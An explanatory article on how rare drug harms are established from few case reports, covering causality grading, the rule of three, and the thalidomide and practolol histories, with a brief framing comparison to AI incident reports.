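# Drug harms established from a handful of case reports, and whether AI failures can be judged the same way

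## Why are case reports usually weak evidence, and why are rare harms found through them anyway?

Every new medicine goes on sale before anyone knows all the harm it can do. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use, looks for the remaining harms, and much of it starts from case reports. A case report is a published or filed account of one patient who fell ill after taking a drug or vaccine, and a case series describes several similar patients. Neither has a comparison group, so doctors ordinarily treat both as suspicions to check. In a few episodes, though, a handful of cases convinced doctors that a product caused harm before anyone had run a trial or a formal study of the harm. The best known involved thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took around 1960, and another involved practolol, a heart drug of the early 1970s. AI raises a similar problem, since the rarest and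 most severe failures of AI systems also tend to reach the public as accounts of single incidents.

### From the clinic to the database

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can write up the case for a medical journal, where reviewers check the account before publication. She can also send a spontaneous report, which is a voluntary report of a suspected harm, made by a clinician or patient to a regulator or the manufacturer. Manufacturers are legally required to report adverse events to the regulator. A report can be valid without proof that the drug caused the harm. The Eurasian Economic Union's rules, for example, require only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected drug and at least one suspected reaction, according to *Stevens–Johnson Syndrome and Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis*, an analysis of Russian reports.

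European reports go to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. American ones go to the Food and Drug Administration, which replaced its separate systems for drugs and vaccines with a single one in March 2026, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. In 2012, EudraVigilance received 536,228 reports about drugs on the market and 34,174 from clinical trials, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*.

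Assessors then search these reports for signals, meaning information that suggests a product may cause an event and is strong enough to justify an investigation. A signal typically takes more than one report, according to *Clinical assessment*, a page by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish centre that works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug monitoring. The main exceptions are designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. Regulators review every report of these events.

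In an invented case, a woman of 35 starts a new migraine tablet and goes deaf in one ear ten days later. Her exposure is having taken the tablet, and everyone else who took it is exposed too, including the thousands who noticed nothing. The background rate is how often the event occurs in comparable people who never took the tablet, say one case of sudden deafness a year for every 5,000 people. If three ear specialists in different towns report such patients within a month, the regulator has a signal. Dechallenge means stopping the tablet to see whether the harm recedes, as it would if her hearing came back four days later. Rechallenge means taking it again to see whether the harm returns, as it would if she took it for her next migraine and was deaf in that ear by evening. General causation is whether the tablet can make anyone deaf, and individual causation is whether it deafened her. Even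 if the tablet can cause deafness, a man who goes deaf after taking it during a bad ear infection may have lost his hearing because of the infection.

### What a single case lacks

Without that second dose, her case would be very weak evidence that the tablet caused her deafness. Nobody can observe the same woman over the same ten days without the tablet, and the report has no comparable group of people who didn't take it. If 100,000 people take the tablet for a year, about 20 of them, or one or two a month, will go deaf even if the tablet is harmless, and each will have taken it before going deaf.

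The report also lacks a denominator, the number of people who took the tablet. If 10,000 people took it for a year, the background rate would produce two cases of deafness, so ten would be five times the expected number. If a million people took it, the expected number would be 200, so ten would be far too few and might mean only that most doctors did not report their cases.

Doctors do not report most adverse drug reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, an analysis of a decade of reports, cites a 2006 estimate that only 5 to 10% of reactions reach the databases. It adds that the shortfall may differ between serious and minor reactions and from drug to drug. Doctors have more reason to report a striking event, or a reaction to a drug they have already heard bad things about, than a patient who took the drug and stayed well. The number of reports therefore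 doesn't show how often a drug causes harm, and a difference between the counts for two drugs may only reflect how much attention each has had.

A randomised trial avoids these faults by design. The investigators assign the drug at random, know how many people they treated, and look for events in both groups on the same schedule. This is why the usual evidence hierarchies that guide clinical practice put large randomised trials and systematic reviews at the top and anecdotal reports at the bottom, as the clinical pharmacologist Aronson observed in *Anecdotage* (2003).

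### Grading one report

Assessors still try to judge reports one at a time. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2008 review that found 34 methods for doing this. Two are in frequent use.

*The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, describes six categories for judging whether a drug caused a reported event. For "certain", the timing must be plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the response to stopping the drug must make pharmacological or pathological sense. The event must also have returned when the drug was given again (rechallenge), unless the case is convincing without this. For "probable", other causes need only be unlikely, and rechallenge is not required. "Possible" covers events that a disease or another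 drug could also explain, and "unlikely" covers those whose timing makes the drug an improbable cause. "Conditional" reports await more data, and "unassessable" reports contain too little information, or information too contradictory, to judge.

A "certain" rating also requires the event to be an objective and specific disorder or a recognised drug phenomenon, such as anaphylaxis (a sudden, violent allergic reaction) straight after a dose of a drug the patient has had before. No other event can qualify, even after a positive rechallenge. Sudden deafness has many causes, so the migraine patient's case would likely be rated "probable" at most.

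The Naranjo score, from 1981, replaces the overall judgement with arithmetic. The assessor answers yes, no or unknown to ten questions, including whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. Each answer carries points, and the total rates the case as definite, probable, possible or doubtful.

Both methods rely on dechallenge and rechallenge, which differ considerably in strength. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, count a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence in drug safety, provided that the diagnosis is firm. They give dechallenge less weight, because an illness that comes and goes may improve by coincidence, and because the result can't be interpreted if the doctor also treated the patient. If the migraine patient had received steroids on the day she stopped the tablet, her recovery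 would prove little. Rechallenge is rarer, because doctors can seldom justify deliberately repeating a suspected harm.

Raters often disagree about how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced raters in Cape Town assess 48 suspected reactions among patients admitted to hospital. For each case, two raters used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted by its developers from Naranjo's questions. The WHO-UMC pairs chose the same category in 34 of the 48 cases, and the Liverpool pairs in 22. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for Liverpool. Whichever method they used, one rater seemed to favour "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". In the Liverpool developers' own study, *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability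 of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors graded 37 published case reports with a kappa of 0.43.

In the Cape Town study, however, the two raters using the WHO-UMC system agreed on every case that either of them called definite. There were only four such cases, and Mouton and colleagues describe three: blood in the urine from warfarin, liver injury from isoniazid and low blood sugar from insulin. Doctors already knew that these drugs could cause these harms. It is much easier to agree that a drug harmed a particular patient when the drug is already known to cause that harm. Assessors of a new harm don't have that help, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre itself says that grading cannot prove the connection between a drug and an event.

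### Why trials miss rare harms

Trials are usually too small to find rare harms. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had received at least one dose before approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

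A short calculation gives the size of harm that such numbers can hide. Suppose that n patients take a drug, that none of them has a particular event, and that the true risk for each patient is p. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, so the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which a clean result would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

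*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this exact bound in general form. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial without a single case, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. For the median ordinary medicine in the European data, the bound is about 1 in 600, and for the median orphan medicine it is about 1 in 110. Bouwman and colleagues found that the yearly median number of people studied, for all new medicines together,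 fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, so these bounds have become looser.

The rule of three assumes that investigators would have noticed the event if it had happened and that they watched for long enough. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that at least 100 patients take a medicine intended for long-term use for a full year before it is approved. If none of the 100 is harmed, the rule still allows for a harm that affects up to 3 in 100 patients within that year, and it can't rule out harms that take longer to appear. Most trials also recruit fairly healthy people with a single disease and leave out pregnant women, children and the elderly (Stricker and Psaty, 2004, *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*), so a harm confined to those groups may have had no chance to appear.

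Even when a case occurs during a trial, it may provide little evidence that the drug caused it. If 3,000 patients take the drug, 3,000 take a placebo and exactly one of the 6,000 has the event, there is a 50% chance that this patient was taking the drug even if the drug is harmless. The result is in effect a single case report, though a well-documented one.

### How the reports come through anyway

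Once a drug is on the market, a rare harm could appear in anyone who takes it. Stricker and Psaty give the example of the United Kingdom, with some 60 million inhabitants. If 1% of them take a drug in a given year, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users will produce 60 cases among the 600,000 people exposed. By the rule of three, a trial would need 30,000 patients on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

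If doctors report 5 to 10% of the 60 cases, the regulator will receive three to six reports. Severe reactions are not necessarily reported more often. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canadian doctors saw 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets, over six years. Only 4% of those cases reached the national monitoring programme.

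Whether anyone notices a handful of cases depends largely on how often the event happens without the drug. Stricker and Psaty expected reactions to stand out if the event was otherwise very rare and to be missed if it was common. Hepatitis is hard to attribute to a drug because it has many other causes, and so is an irregular heartbeat in patients taking the drug to treat one. Within those limits, voluntary reporting has a good record. An earlier study traced 18 important adverse reactions and found that voluntary reports, mostly in journals, had detected and verified 14 of them. Writing in 2004, Stricker and Psaty rated journals well above monitoring centres for finding harms, as they thought the centres had too few staff and too many industry reports of known reactions or unrelated events. They still wanted epidemiological studies to confirm and measure the harms that reports identified.

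Much of what doctors know about drug harms has never gone beyond case reports. In *Anecdotes as evidence*, Aronson (2003) counted 1,075 anecdotes, about a third of the total, among the 3,252 citations in a yearbook that reviewed the world literature on adverse drug reactions for 2000. The standard advice, which Aronson and Hauben (2006) take as their starting point in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, is to verify such reports through formal studies. But a study takes time, during which patients go on taking the drug, and for a very rare harm it may never gather enough cases. *Case Reports as Evidence in Pharmacovigilance* (2014) claims that a few anecdotes, sometimes just one, can be definitive proof. If that is right, case reports are not always weak evidence, and a regulator with three of them needs to know whether they are enough to establish the harm.

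## How did doctors conclude that thalidomide caused birth defects?

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957, under the name Contergan, and advertised it as completely harmless. Mice had survived enormous doses, but nobody had given the drug to pregnant animals. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the mice survived because they absorbed so little of it, and the company's researchers never measured how much reached their blood.

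Doctors soon found that thalidomide also relieved morning sickness, and companies sold it in 46 countries under various names. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects between 1957 and 1962. The most conspicuous defect was phocomelia, in which the long bones of an arm or leg are missing or very short, so the hand or foot grows close to the body. Doctors had to trace the defects back to the drug, which took more than two years.

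### A new defect without a known cause

In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a child with phocomelia of the arms and legs. He found no precedent in the German medical literature or in the records of the Bavarian Institution for Crippled Children, which went back to 1913. This suggested that the background rate was close to zero, but it did not show the cause. A single case could have resulted from a mutation or from an infection in the mother. Weidenbach didn't find the answer until 1965, when he established that the mother was prescribed Grippex, a flu remedy containing thalidomide, between the 25th and 35th day after conception.

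At a meeting of German paediatricians in September 1960, Kosenow and Pfeiffer presented two children with severe skeletal malformations and other defects, such as a narrowed duodenum and a birthmark on the upper lip. The children had been born in the same small town on 28 and 29 February that year. Two families are unlikely to produce the same new inherited disorder on consecutive days, so the coincidence suggested that something external had harmed both children.

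In September 1961, Wiedemann reported that his clinic had seen 13 children with such limb defects in the past ten months, compared with four between 1950 and 1959, a roughly fortyfold increase in the monthly rate. He ruled out infection, radiation, contraceptive chemicals and attempted abortion, and concluded that some newly introduced poison was responsible. A month earlier, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz had estimated that gross defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in Hamburg, and perhaps 100 times as common in some towns further west.

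The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke writes in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* that doctors eventually discovered the harm because the defect was visually striking and almost unheard of. By the autumn of 1961, the German doctors knew that they had an epidemic and that its cause was probably new, but they still had to find out which of the many new things in their patients' lives was responsible.

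### Why the drug escaped suspicion

The paediatrician Weicker had come close in August 1961. He had collected detailed histories of 20 affected children, and five of the mothers mentioned Contergan (thalidomide). He couldn't tell whether five out of 20 was a lot because he didn't know how many mothers of healthy babies had taken the drug. A quarter of mothers may have looked like ordinary use, since thalidomide held 40% of the German sedative market at its height, according to the radiologist McCredie in *The thalidomide story*. When Weicker later questioned mothers of unaffected babies, two in 90 had taken it. At that rate, he would have expected fewer than one mention in 20 histories.

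Weicker dropped the idea that thalidomide was the cause because someone told him, wrongly, that Americans used it widely and had no cases of phocomelia. His reasoning was sound, since a drug that causes an epidemic in one country should cause one wherever pregnant women take it in similar numbers. But thalidomide was not on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the application at the Food and Drug Administration, had held up approval for a year, partly because she wanted evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, the American licensee meanwhile gave it to doctors for loosely run trials, and hundreds of pregnant women took it, far fewer than if it had been widely used.

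The histories also understated how many mothers had taken the drug. Lenz had asked one affected parent about new drugs and received a list of ten that did not include Contergan. Linde Schulte-Hillen, the mother of an affected boy, couldn't remember taking it until she recalled that her father had died when she was a month pregnant and that the whole family had taken a sedative after the funeral. *Time*'s Medicine section reported in 1962 that a Scottish doctor, A. L. Speirs, had asked ten mothers of malformed babies about their drugs and got vague or negative answers. *Canadian Thalidomide Experience* (Webb, 1963) reported that only 60 of 112 mothers of affected children had received the drug on a doctor's prescription, so a search of prescriptions alone would have missed nearly half.

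Thalidomide's many names also made it harder to trace. Some women, including Weidenbach's patient, took it in combined remedies whose names did not show that they contained it. Lenz (1962), in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, listed seven other brand names for the drug that Germans knew as Contergan. Doctors in Hamburg and Sydney could be prescribing the same drug without realising it.

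### Three births in Sydney

The Sydney obstetrician William McBride came to suspect thalidomide after delivering three babies with similar defects. The first, born at Crown Street Women's Hospital on 4 May 1961, had phocomelia of both arms and a blocked bowel. It was the first case of phocomelia he had seen there in seven years of practice, although the hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year. He did not yet suspect the drug, and five days later he wrote to Distillers, which sold it in Britain and Australia as Distaval, to praise it as a treatment for morning sickness. He delivered a second baby with similar limb defects on 24 May and a third on 8 June. All three babies died. Chance alone would very rarely produce three such births in five weeks.

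There were other possible explanations for the birth defects. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, describes how the medical superintendent, John Newlinds, had already noticed that the rate of malformations at the hospital was three times the national average. He and his wife had marked the mothers' addresses on a wall map, and some of the pins clustered around a nuclear reactor south of the city. The nurses had also noticed that the affected women were all McBride's patients.

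McBride went through the case notes, wondering whether the three mothers had shared an illness or lived near the reactor. All three had complained of nausea, and he had given them Distaval and no other drug. The notes alone could not show whether the nausea or the drug had caused the defects. But women had always had nausea in pregnancy, while limb defects like these were new to the hospital. Distaval was also new to his practice. He had agreed to try it only in September 1960, after a sales representative visited him.

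McBride then looked for a reason why the drug might harm an embryo. The company's brochure recorded no tests in pregnancy, but it said that thalidomide came from glutamic acid. Aminopterin, a cancer drug that doctors knew could cause abortion in early pregnancy, came from the same acid. McBride also remembered a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. He guessed that the drug crossed the placenta and interfered with cell growth. The chemistry was speculative, but it gave him an answer to the claim that a drug so safe in adults must be safe for a fetus.

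The hospital stopped using thalidomide on 13 June, five days after the third birth. Others found the evidence much less persuasive. Distillers' sales manager in Sydney thought the theory preposterous, because Britain and other countries had used the drug for years and someone would surely have noticed. Weicker had made a similar mistaken argument about America. The sales manager was wrong because German doctors were then seeing hundreds of such babies without knowing why. McBride twice asked the professor of pharmacology at the University of Sydney to test the drug on animals, but the professor considered the evidence circumstantial and the expense unjustified.

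McBride didn't publish his suspicion in the medical press until 16 December 1961, when *The Lancet* printed his letter. In McBride (1961), *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, he wrote that about 1.5% of all babies had congenital abnormalities, while almost 20% of babies exposed to thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, and he asked whether readers had seen anything similar. He gave no counts, so readers couldn't tell whether 20% meant three babies in 15 or 30 in 150. But his comparison understated the contrast, because the 1.5% included every kind of abnormality, however mild.

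### Lenz's warning

By then the drug was off the German and British markets, mainly because of Lenz. He had spent months interviewing affected families with Karl Schulte-Hillen, Linde's husband. On 11 November 1961 the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned that she had taken Contergan. The next day a father in another family told Lenz he thought Contergan was the cause, because he had read that it damaged nerves. Doctors had by then linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to long-term use.

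Lenz told Weicker, who went back through a now large collection of histories and found 34 with positive evidence that the mother had taken thalidomide. Asking about one named drug can prompt false memories as well as true ones, so these answers needed checking. Still, the increase from five mothers to 34 fits what Linde Schulte-Hillen's case had shown about open questions. Wiedemann and Kosenow had their own confirming evidence.

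Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and sent a registered letter the next day. He argued that waiting for proof was indefensible, and that the company should stop selling the drug until someone had conclusively shown it to be safe. At a paediatric conference that weekend, he said he suspected a particular drug but didn't name it. He admitted he couldn't yet prove the connection, and warned that every month of delay would mean dozens more damaged babies.

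The company's representatives met Lenz and health officials several times over the following week. They raised the possibility of legal action and offered to add a warning for pregnant women to the label. Lenz told them that the case was not definitively proven but that there could be no reasonable doubt. The press reported the story on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed babies

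Doctors first suspected that thalidomide caused birth defects after seeing a few cases, and proved it later using many more. When sales stopped, nobody had published a comparison between mothers who had taken the drug and mothers who hadn't. University of Pittsburgh lecture notes, drawing on a 1979 review, describe three studies that supplied the missing evidence in different ways.

Lenz and his colleague Knapp studied 46 mothers in Germany whose babies had phocomelia or amelia (a limb missing altogether), and found that 41 of them (89%) had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. They had no comparison group, but the figure was still remarkable because nobody believed that nine in ten pregnant women took the drug. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) also reported that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, about one in 590, had the new pattern of defects, while other malformations had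 not become more common. If doctors had only become better at noticing or recording malformations, the other kinds should have risen too.

The size of the increase was harder to establish because the defect had been so rare before 1959 that nobody had a good measurement of its background rate. *Every 200th German Baby* (The Press, 1962) reported Lenz's estimate that about one baby in 50,000 had been deformed before the drug went on sale. The Hamburg figure implies an 85-fold rise from that rate, far above the tenfold rise he had estimated a year earlier.

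Weicker added the missing controls. He compared 50 malformed babies with 90 others and found that 34 mothers in the first group had taken thalidomide, against two in the second. This is a case-control study, which starts from people with and without the harm and looks back at what they took. The usual summary is the odds ratio:

(34 ÷ 16) ÷ (2 ÷ 88) ≈ 94.

For a rare harm, the odds ratio is roughly how many times the exposure multiplies the risk. The estimate is imprecise because only two control mothers had taken thalidomide. One more would have lowered it to about 60, and one fewer would have raised it to about 190.

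A mother whose baby has no arms will search her memory harder than a mother whose baby is well. This could exaggerate the difference in reported use, but it could not plausibly create a difference this large. Even if the control mothers had forgotten nine of every ten exposures, so that 20 of the 90 had really taken the drug, the odds ratio would still be above 7.

McBride worked in the other direction, starting with mothers who had received thalidomide and then looking at their babies. By 1963 he had identified 41 babies whose mothers had received the drug at his hospital during the first 16 weeks of pregnancy, and 14 of them (34%) had skeletal limb defects. Among 21,485 other babies born in the same part of Sydney between 1957 and 1962, 52 had such defects (0.24%). At that rate, the expected number among 41 babies would be about 0.1. He identified the exposed group from prescriptions, so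 the mothers' memories of their pregnancies mattered much less. The 14 may well include the three babies who first made him suspect the drug, in which case they were counted both as the reason for the theory and as evidence for it. Without those three, the figure would be 11 of 38 (29%), and the conclusion would be the same.

### The day of the dose

The comparisons did not rule out that whatever led women to take the sedative, perhaps an illness or severe nausea, had itself harmed the embryo. The best evidence against this came from the dates on which the mothers took the drug.

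In 1965, Edelgard Nowack studied how birth defects related to when mothers had taken thalidomide (translated in Newman, 2014, *English translations of 3 early German papers*). She had 945 records of malformed children whose mothers reported taking the drug, and kept the 82 with a precise account of when the mother took it, supported by prescriptions, medical records and statements. She counted the days from the first day of the mother's last period, because most women remember that date and few know when they conceived. For each defect, she looked for a span of days in which all the mothers of children with that defect had taken the drug at least once.

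| Defect | Children | Days after last period |
|---|---|---|
| Outer ears missing | 14 | 34–38 |
| Thumbs missing or tiny | 6 | 35–40 |
| Arms missing | 10 | 38–43 |
| Phocomelia of the arms | 37 | 38–49 |
| Defects of the thumb side of the arm | 16 | 39–45 |
| Phocomelia of the legs | 18 | 40–47 |
| Legs missing | 3 | 41–45 |
| Defects of the shin and foot | 8 | 45–47 |
| Thumbs with three segments | 3 | 46–50 |

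The defects follow the order in which the embryo forms its parts, with ears and thumbs first, then arms, then legs. Within a limb, earlier doses did more damage. A mother who took the drug around day 40 after her last period might have a baby with no arms, while one who first took it on day 47 might have a baby with an extra joint in the thumb. The first German cases also fit this pattern. Weidenbach's patient received her flu remedy on what would be about days 39 to 49, and her child had phocomelia of the arms and legs. The two mothers Kosenow and Pfeiffer described received thalidomide between days 44 and 46.

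The link between the day a mother took thalidomide and the type of defect her baby had is very hard to explain if the drug was not the cause. A confused mother could wrongly report taking a sleeping pill, but she would not know which day went with which defect. If an underlying illness had caused the defects, it would have had to occur on the same days the women took the tablets, and they took them for very different reasons, including flu, nausea and sleeplessness after a funeral.

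Nowack's study included only malformed children, so it can't show how often the drug did harm. Even hospital records could mislead. One record showed a tablet only on days 45 and 47, but the mother remembered getting one almost every night from day 40 to day 49. A few children fell outside the spans, and Nowack explained some of these by late conception, which is plausible, but she proposed it after seeing the result. To avoid building the pattern into the data, she settled conflicting dates using only the facts of each case, not the dates in other cases.

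Nowack also reviewed reports of five children whose mothers had allegedly taken thalidomide only after the sensitive period. One mother had irregular cycles and may have conceived late. Three other children had spina bifida, Down's syndrome and an unspecified malformation of one hand, respectively, which their own doctors did not attribute to thalidomide. The fifth, whose mother took the drug between days 115 and 119, supposedly had the typical defects, but the report gave no details. Nowack found no instance of such late intake in her 945 records.

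Lenz and Knapp first placed the critical period, when thalidomide could cause birth defects, between days 27 and 40 after conception. Nowack later put it at 34 to 50 days after the last menstrual period, or roughly days 20 to 36 after conception. Vargesson's review still uses Nowack's range.

Evidence from twins also ruled out heredity as the cause. Some doctors had earlier thought such limb defects were inherited, partly because they had seen identical twins who both had them. In *Zwillinge mit Extremitätenmißbildungen*, Pfeiffer, Weicker and colleagues (1963) studied 18 pairs of twins from the epidemic, and in almost every pair both twins had the defects. At least seven pairs were a boy and a girl, who are no more alike genetically than any brother and sister. But they had shared a womb, so the drug had reached both twins on the same day.

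### Warkany's doubts and the end of the epidemic

In April 1962 Josef Warkany, then probably the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, still doubted that thalidomide caused them. He pointed out that some mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy and had normal children, and that some mothers of children with phocomelia said they had never taken it.

The sensitive period largely resolves the first objection. A woman who started the drug in her third month could have a child with normal limbs. McBride's 41 mothers had received it at some point in the first 16 weeks, so it's not surprising that most of their babies had no limb defects.

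The second objection relied on the mothers' memories and their knowledge of which drugs they had taken, and both were poor. McCredie, who later helped decide which Australian children were victims of thalidomide, recalls that some mothers who had denied taking it admitted they had once compensation was available. Compensation also attracted claimants with no proven exposure, so reports of exposure could be wrong in either direction. A few cases without exposure were to be expected anyway, because very rare genetic conditions can also cause phocomelia.

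Warkany came to accept that thalidomide was the cause, but the decisive evidence for him was that the epidemic ended after the drug left the market. Stopping thalidomide could not restore a child's arms, so dechallenge, which means stopping a drug to see whether the harm goes away, was possible only across the population. McCredie dates the end of the epidemic to eight months after the withdrawal. That is the delay to expect if the drug was the cause, because an embryo exposed on day 34 to 50 of a 280-day pregnancy is born 230 to 246 days later, or about eight months.

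The start of the outbreak and its geography also fit thalidomide as the cause. The first affected child Lenz traced was born in December 1956, almost a year before Contergan went on sale, but the father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home for his wife. West Germany had thousands of affected children, while East Germany, which did not sell the drug, had none. Canada had more than 100, and the United States very few. Any other cause would have had to appear and disappear at the same times as thalidomide, and in the same countries.

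Thalidomide's later use in Brazil has provided something like a rechallenge. Doctors there use the drug to treat complications of leprosy, and some patients have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger. Vargesson reports that children have been born there with damage similar to the damage seen from 1957 to 1962.

Laboratory evidence played almost no part in the original conclusion. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, published the first animal results on 28 April 1962, five months after the drug was withdrawn. He showed that pregnant rabbits given thalidomide had young with shortened front legs. Other laboratories reported no effect, partly because rats often reabsorbed damaged embryos and partly because the drug breaks down quickly in solution. Researchers identified a molecular target, the protein cereblon, only decades later.

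## How was a previously unknown syndrome traced to practolol?

Unlike thalidomide, which caused a defect visible at birth, practolol harmed adults slowly and in several organs, and most of the early signs looked like ordinary diseases. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) launched the drug in June 1970 under the name Eraldin. It was a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart by blocking some of the effects of adrenaline. Doctors prescribed it for irregular heartbeats, high blood pressure and angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. ICI already sold an older beta-blocker, propranolol. According to a minister's speech in Hansard (1976), the official record of the British Parliament, practolol was an advance because patients who also had asthma or bronchitis could take it.

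Some patients who took practolol for months or years developed a scaly rash that resembled psoriasis. Some had dry, sore eyes and scars on the conjunctiva, the thin membrane over the white of the eye. A smaller number developed sclerosing peritonitis, in which a membrane of fibrous tissue grows around the bowel and can block it. Doctors named the whole pattern the oculomucocutaneous syndrome, after the eyes, mucous membranes and skin.

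### Skin, then eyes, then bowel

The first reports were of skin trouble. In May 1972 *The Lancet* published a report of exfoliative dermatitis, in which the skin peels over much of the body. Two reports in 1973 described a few patients with an illness like lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government on drug risks, had also received some reports of reactions to practolol, but according to a minister's answer in Hansard, none gave serious cause for concern before June 1974.

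The link between the rashes and the eye disease emerged in letters to the *British Medical Journal*. Felix and Ive (1974) cited the 1972 report in a May letter, *Skin reactions to practolol*. On 8 June the journal printed another letter under the same heading, *Skin reactions to practolol* (1974). This is probably the letter that Sydney Tierney, a Birmingham MP, later described to the Commons as concerning patients with both inflamed eyes and rashes, who seemed to have nothing in common except practolol.

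The minister who replied to Tierney explained that other doctors had referred the worst cases to certain specialists. In 1974 these specialists noticed that the unfamiliar rashes and eye problems occurred almost only in people who had taken practolol at some point, and they told ICI once they had seen a number of such cases. On 12 July, about five weeks after the June letter, ICI wrote to doctors and pharmacists, advising them to stop the drug in any patient with these signs and to report the case. The committee had agreed to the warning while it still had few reports.

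In November 1974, Felix, Ive and Dahl described 21 patients with rashes whom they had seen over the previous two years (*Cutaneous and Ocular Reactions to Practolol*). Some rashes resembled eczema, lupus or lichen planus (an itchy inflammation of the skin), while others were a psoriasis-like eruption that the doctors considered highly characteristic. Three patients had lasting eye damage. On 21 December *The Lancet* published the first account of sclerosing peritonitis in patients taking practolol.

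*Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, March 1975) described 27 patients with dry, scarred or shrunken conjunctivas. Three had profound loss of sight, though most still saw well. Some of the 27 also had rashes, ulcers in the nose, peritonitis, inflammation around the lungs or inner ear damage. The series therefore linked conditions that four or five different clinics would normally treat.

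### Why doctors blamed practolol

Nobody had described this combination before. A man of 60 may well have a rash or dry eyes for reasons unrelated to his tablets. But ordinary disease is a poor explanation when patients in different clinics have an odd rash together with scarred eyes, and some also have a bowel wrapped in fibrous tissue, especially if nearly all of them have taken the same drug.

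Patients took other beta-blockers for the same heart conditions, and those drugs also block adrenaline. If either heart disease or the blocking of adrenaline had caused the syndrome, it should have appeared in those patients too. Many patients who had reacted to practolol later took another beta-blocker without trouble.

Some doctors reported similar signs with other beta-blockers. Holt and Waddington (1975), in *Oculocutaneous reaction to oxprenolol*, attributed a reaction of the skin and eyes to oxprenolol. Cubey and Taylor (1975), in *Ocular reaction to propranolol and resolution on continued treatment*, described an eye reaction to propranolol that cleared up on a different beta-blocker. These reports weakened any claim that only practolol could affect the skin or eyes, but they didn't show that other beta-blockers caused the full syndrome. At the end of the 1970s, specialists still regarded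 the syndrome as unique to practolol.

Wright's patients improved when they stopped the drug (dechallenge), but most still produced too few tears. Scars remain after their cause is removed, so this partial recovery was compatible with harm from practolol, though less convincing than a full recovery would have been.

The evidence was much clearer for the rash. *Aggravation of Psoriasis and Occurrence of Psoriasiform Cutaneous Eruptions Induced by Practolol* (Søndergaard, Wadskov and colleagues, 1976) describes 12 patients studied in Copenhagen, 11 of whom had skin trouble. It began to fade within days of stopping the drug, and in the patients without earlier psoriasis it was gone after three weeks. Five patients then volunteered to take practolol again, and the skin symptoms of all five returned within three days. Three of the five had had psoriasis for decades, and psoriasis comes and goes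 by itself, but all five relapsing so soon after a dose would be a strange coincidence. The report mentions no placebo, which would have helped to rule out an effect of expectation on complaints such as itching.

Nobody could repeat the experiment for the more serious harms. The Copenhagen doctors stopped testing patients with eye symptoms once they realised the damage might be permanent. The strongest evidence that practolol caused the syndrome therefore concerned the rash, its mildest part. Doctors connected the eye and bowel disease to the drug largely because it occurred in the same kind of patient as the rash, and sometimes in the same person.

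### What the antibodies explained

Blood tests suggested that the immune system was involved. Antinuclear factor, an antibody against the nuclei of the patient's own cells, is typical of lupus. In one comparison it appeared in 24% of women and 16% of men taking practolol, against 5% and 4% of those not taking it. In March 1975 another team reported antibodies that bound to epithelium, the tissue that covers the skin and other body surfaces. This might explain why one drug injured such different organs.

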